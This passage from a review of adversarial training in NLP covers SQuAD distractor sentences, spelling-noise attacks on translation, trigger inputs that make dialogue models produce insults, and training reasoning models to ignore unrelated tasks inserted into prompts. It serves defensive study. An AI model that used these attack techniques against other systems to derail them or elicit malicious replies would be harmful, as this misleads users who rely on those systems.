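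Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both clues. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and picks each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type, so a false location is no longer always "Chicago". They tested it on an extended version of BiDAF that ranked third among single systems on SQuAD in January 2018. Attack examples made up 20% of the training data.

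| Test set | Trained on SQuAD only | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor at the end) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The distractor's position was the more important clue. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. A model trained with distractors only at the start had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.81 when the distractor came first and 60.22 when it came last.

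AddSentDiverse gives broader protection, but every adversarial test set in the table still uses distractors made by altering the question, as AddSent does. A model could score well by rejecting any sentence that looks like an altered copy of the question, much as Si and colleagues' retrained RoBERTa did.

Wang and Bansal also marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. Without attack examples, these marks raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60, probably because ordinary SQuAD questions rarely require a model to notice an antonym. Combined with AddSentDiverse, the marks raised the score to 78.91 and nearly removed the loss on clean passages. The marks come from WordNet, so, as with KAR, the benefit may not extend to distractors from another source.

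Most of the remaining errors had little to do with the attack. Even without a distractor, the final model had failed on 88 of the questions, and only 46 of its wrong answers came from the distractor.

### Spelling noise in translation

Belinkov and Bisk trained their charCNN translator on text with one kind of noise and tested it on the others. They made a single noisy copy of the training set for each experiment. These are the BLEU scores for French:

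| Training text | Clean | Adjacent swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Adjacent swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambles, typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

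Each model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on. Training on full scrambles also protected against swaps, since a swap is a mild scramble, but not the reverse. Otherwise, training on one kind of noise barely protected against other kinds, and some kinds of training made other noise more harmful.

The model trained on the mixture handled every type of noise in it, but scored 5.6 points lower on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters in the network learn to handle different noises. In the model trained only on scrambles, the weights within each filter were nearly equal, so the filters almost ignored letter order. The weights varied much more in the models trained on typos or natural errors, and the mixed model was in between. A simpler model may not be able to handle different noises separately in this way. MeanChar, which averages a word's letters, scored only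 about 3 BLEU in French after training on the same mixture.

The high scores on natural errors warrant some caution because the training and test errors came from the same lookup tables, which list fewer than three errors per word on average. A model trained on natural errors had therefore already seen many of the exact misspellings in the test.

#### Adding gradient-based edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit in each word, using flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found among natural errors. They trained one model on random edits and another on edits chosen by gradient. For a third, the ensemble model, half the noisy examples came from the gradient attack and half from scrambles and natural errors. The table gives the models' French scores, with Belinkov and Bisk's mixture for comparison.

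| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typo | Full scramble | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
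| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on gradient edits, the stronger attack, protected against random edits as well as training on random edits did, but the model trained on random edits scored only 13.60 against gradient edits. Training on gradient edits also helped against keyboard typos, which are a kind of flip, but barely helped against full scrambles.

The ensemble averaged 32.30 over the six tests, and the older mixture averaged 25.20. The lead comes entirely from the last two columns, because both models average 33.0 on the first four. The ensemble had trained on gradient edits and the mixture had not, so the result mainly confirms that training on a kind of edit makes a model more robust to it. The last column may also exaggerate the gap, because Ebrahimi and colleagues built the gradient attack on each noise-trained model from text that already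 contained the noise that model had trained on, but built the attack on the ensemble from clean text.

### Whether synthetic noise prepares a model for real mistakes

Belinkov and Bisk found that no model trained only on synthetic noise could translate text with natural errors well. In French, the best of these models scored 18.71, only slightly higher than the model trained on clean text, which scored 17.42.

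Karpukhin and colleagues got a much better result with synthetic noise. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and put one random character error in each of the others, with deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps each affecting 10% of the words. They generated new errors on every pass through the data. On German text with the maximum rate of natural errors, this training raised the BLEU score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

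They credit deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not use. Both change the distances between the remaining letters, so the network has to rely less on exact positions. Omitted letters were also common in the real German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined. To test the explanation, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models with only one type of noise, and with all types except one:

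| Type of noise | BLEU with only this type | BLEU with all types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, the gain shrank from 10.85 points to 2.47. Deletions alone gave only 4.90, so they matter most, but the full gain also requires the others.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same type of network as Belinkov and Bisk but included deletions and insertions, so their results provide a second check. The next table gives the share of the BLEU loss from natural errors that each kind of training recovered, calculated from the published scores.

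| Training noise | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, best synthetic noise | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, random edits | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, gradient edits | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | 50% | 28% | 21% |

Random edits with deletions did better than Belinkov and Bisk's noise in all three languages, which supports the explanation. But they recovered less than half as much as Karpukhin and colleagues' training, so deletions do not account for the whole difference. Karpukhin and colleagues also used a Transformer and left most words intact, while the other two teams altered most or all of the words in each noisy sentence. None of the three studies separates these factors.

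Synthetic noise can therefore at least partly prepare a model for real mistakes, if it resembles them closely enough. The benefit is small when mistakes are rare. When 2.4% of the German words contained natural errors, training on synthetic noise raised the score by only 0.22 points. The training also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score rose by 0.5 from French to English and fell by 0.5 from English to French. Much of the unusual language in these posts is deliberate, such as "catho" for "catholique", and random typing errors do not imitate it.

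### Teaching a dialogue model when to change its reply

For edits that should not change the reply, Niu and Bansal paired the edited message with the original human reply and continued ordinary training. This does not work for an edit that reverses the message, because the original reply is now wrong and nobody has written a correct one. They used a max-margin loss instead, which only requires the old reply to become less probable:

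$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\big)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the original message, *a*ᵢ the edited one and *t*ᵢ the human reply. The first sum is the ordinary loss, and the weight *α* is 1. The second sum penalises the model unless the reply's log probability is at least *M* = 0.1 higher after the original message than after the edited one. For example, if the log probability is −20 after the original and −20.04 after the edited message, the penalty is 0.06. The penalty reaches zero once the reply is about 10.5% more probable after the original message.

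The table shows VHRED's F1 scores for technical verbs. After negation or an antonym, a lower score is better.

| Edit used in training | Edited input, before training | Edited input, after training | Clean input, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word dropout | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |
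| All Should-Not-Change edits | | | 6.74 |

Training on all the Should-Not-Change edits raised VHRED's score on clean input by 13%, from 5.94. In a comparison of 100 replies to clean messages, human judges preferred the retrained model 49% of the time and the original 28%. Training on random swaps alone raised the clean score to 6.42, although swaps had not lowered the original model's score. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from more varied training data rather than repairing a weakness.

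Niu and Bansal tested each retrained model only on clean input and on the kind of edit it was trained on, so it is unclear whether, for example, a model trained on negation would detect an antonym. They also found that changing the model can sometimes replace adversarial training. Grammar errors lowered the original VHRED's score from 5.94 to 5.60, but only from 5.99 to 5.86 when the model used subword units for input and output.

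### Negative training against malicious replies

Trigger inputs need a different remedy, since the aim is to stop the model from giving a particular reply at all. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used their earlier search, gibbs-enum, to find an input that made a malicious reply too probable. They then changed the parameters to make that reply less likely and an ordinary training reply *y* to a message *x* more likely:

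$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{trigger}}) + \eta\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

*η* is the step size and *λ* is the weight of the ordinary example. The program repeats the update until the trigger no longer works, then moves on to the next malicious reply. It goes through the list 20 times, searching for new triggers each time.

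At first, this also penalised common words in the malicious replies, such as "you" and "are", so the model gave them too little probability in normal conversation. He and Glass exempted six common words and the marker that ends a reply. In "i hate you", only "hate" then receives a negative update.

They trained on 500 malicious replies and tested on 500 others. In another version, they added 2,000 automatic paraphrases of the training replies. The table shows how often the search still found a trigger for a reply. The figures are average hits for Switchboard and the stricter minimum hits for the other two datasets, and the inputs did not have to look natural.

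| Dataset | Training replies, before / after | Test replies, before | Test replies, after | Test replies, after training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% / 0% | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.8% / 3.8% | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% / 5.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |

Negative training clearly also worked on replies outside the training list, but many of these were close rewordings of replies on it. The training list includes "i will kill you" and "you are stupid", and the test list includes "i 'm going to kill you" and "you are so stupid". The results do not show whether the training would prevent a new kind of insult. Normal replies hardly changed. The ten most probable replies beam search found for a message before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

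### Training reasoning models to ignore distractors

Recent defences use the same idea on language models. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained four small reasoning models to ignore unrelated tasks inserted into a prompt. The inserted tasks were mathematics, coding, logic, bracket-matching and arithmetic problems, placed at various positions in ordinary requests. Larger models wrote answers, and an AI judge kept the correct ones that ignored the inserted task. The small models first learned to imitate about 5,100 of these answers. They then trained on 1,500 pairs of good and distracted answers using direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

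The table gives their accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test.

| Model | No attack, before training | Under attack, before training | Under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 30.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3% | 13.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0% | 4.5% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 7.2% | 55.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. Preference training alone raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy only to 4.9%. Even after both stages, each model's accuracy under attack was still about 20 points or more below its original accuracy on clean prompts.

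The inserted tasks in training and testing came from the same families, so the experiment does not test a new kind of distractor. Some individual problems probably appeared in both, since the mathematics problems came from the 2025 AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems a year.

Lee and colleagues, in their 2026 study of irrelevant context, found that imitation usually made models worse. They trained three models on questions with random documents, random conversations or question-specific hard negatives. They compared imitation with two forms of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only a correct final answer, and the other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in the prompt. These are the average scores with hard negatives, which as before are harmonic means over eleven datasets:

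| Model | No extra training | Imitation | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues blame the losses on forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns to imitate new answers. The results may also differ because the tasks did. Zhang and colleagues' models had to learn to ignore an instruction, while Lee and colleagues' models had to work out which parts of a long text were useful.

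Rewarding the use of evidence reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor, so the models learned to filter text to some extent. But reading comprehension improved unevenly. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's score on MuSiQue's multi-text questions rose only from 17.5 to 20.5, while the DeepSeek model's rose from 8.1 to 30.3. Qwen3-4B improved more on competition mathematics, from 14.4 to 25.5. That gain may partly reflect better general reasoning.

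The training and test sets contained different distractor texts, which Lee and colleagues checked for overlap, but both sets used the same three kinds of distractor. Neither study tested the model on a kind left out of training, which would directly measure protection against new kinds of distractor.
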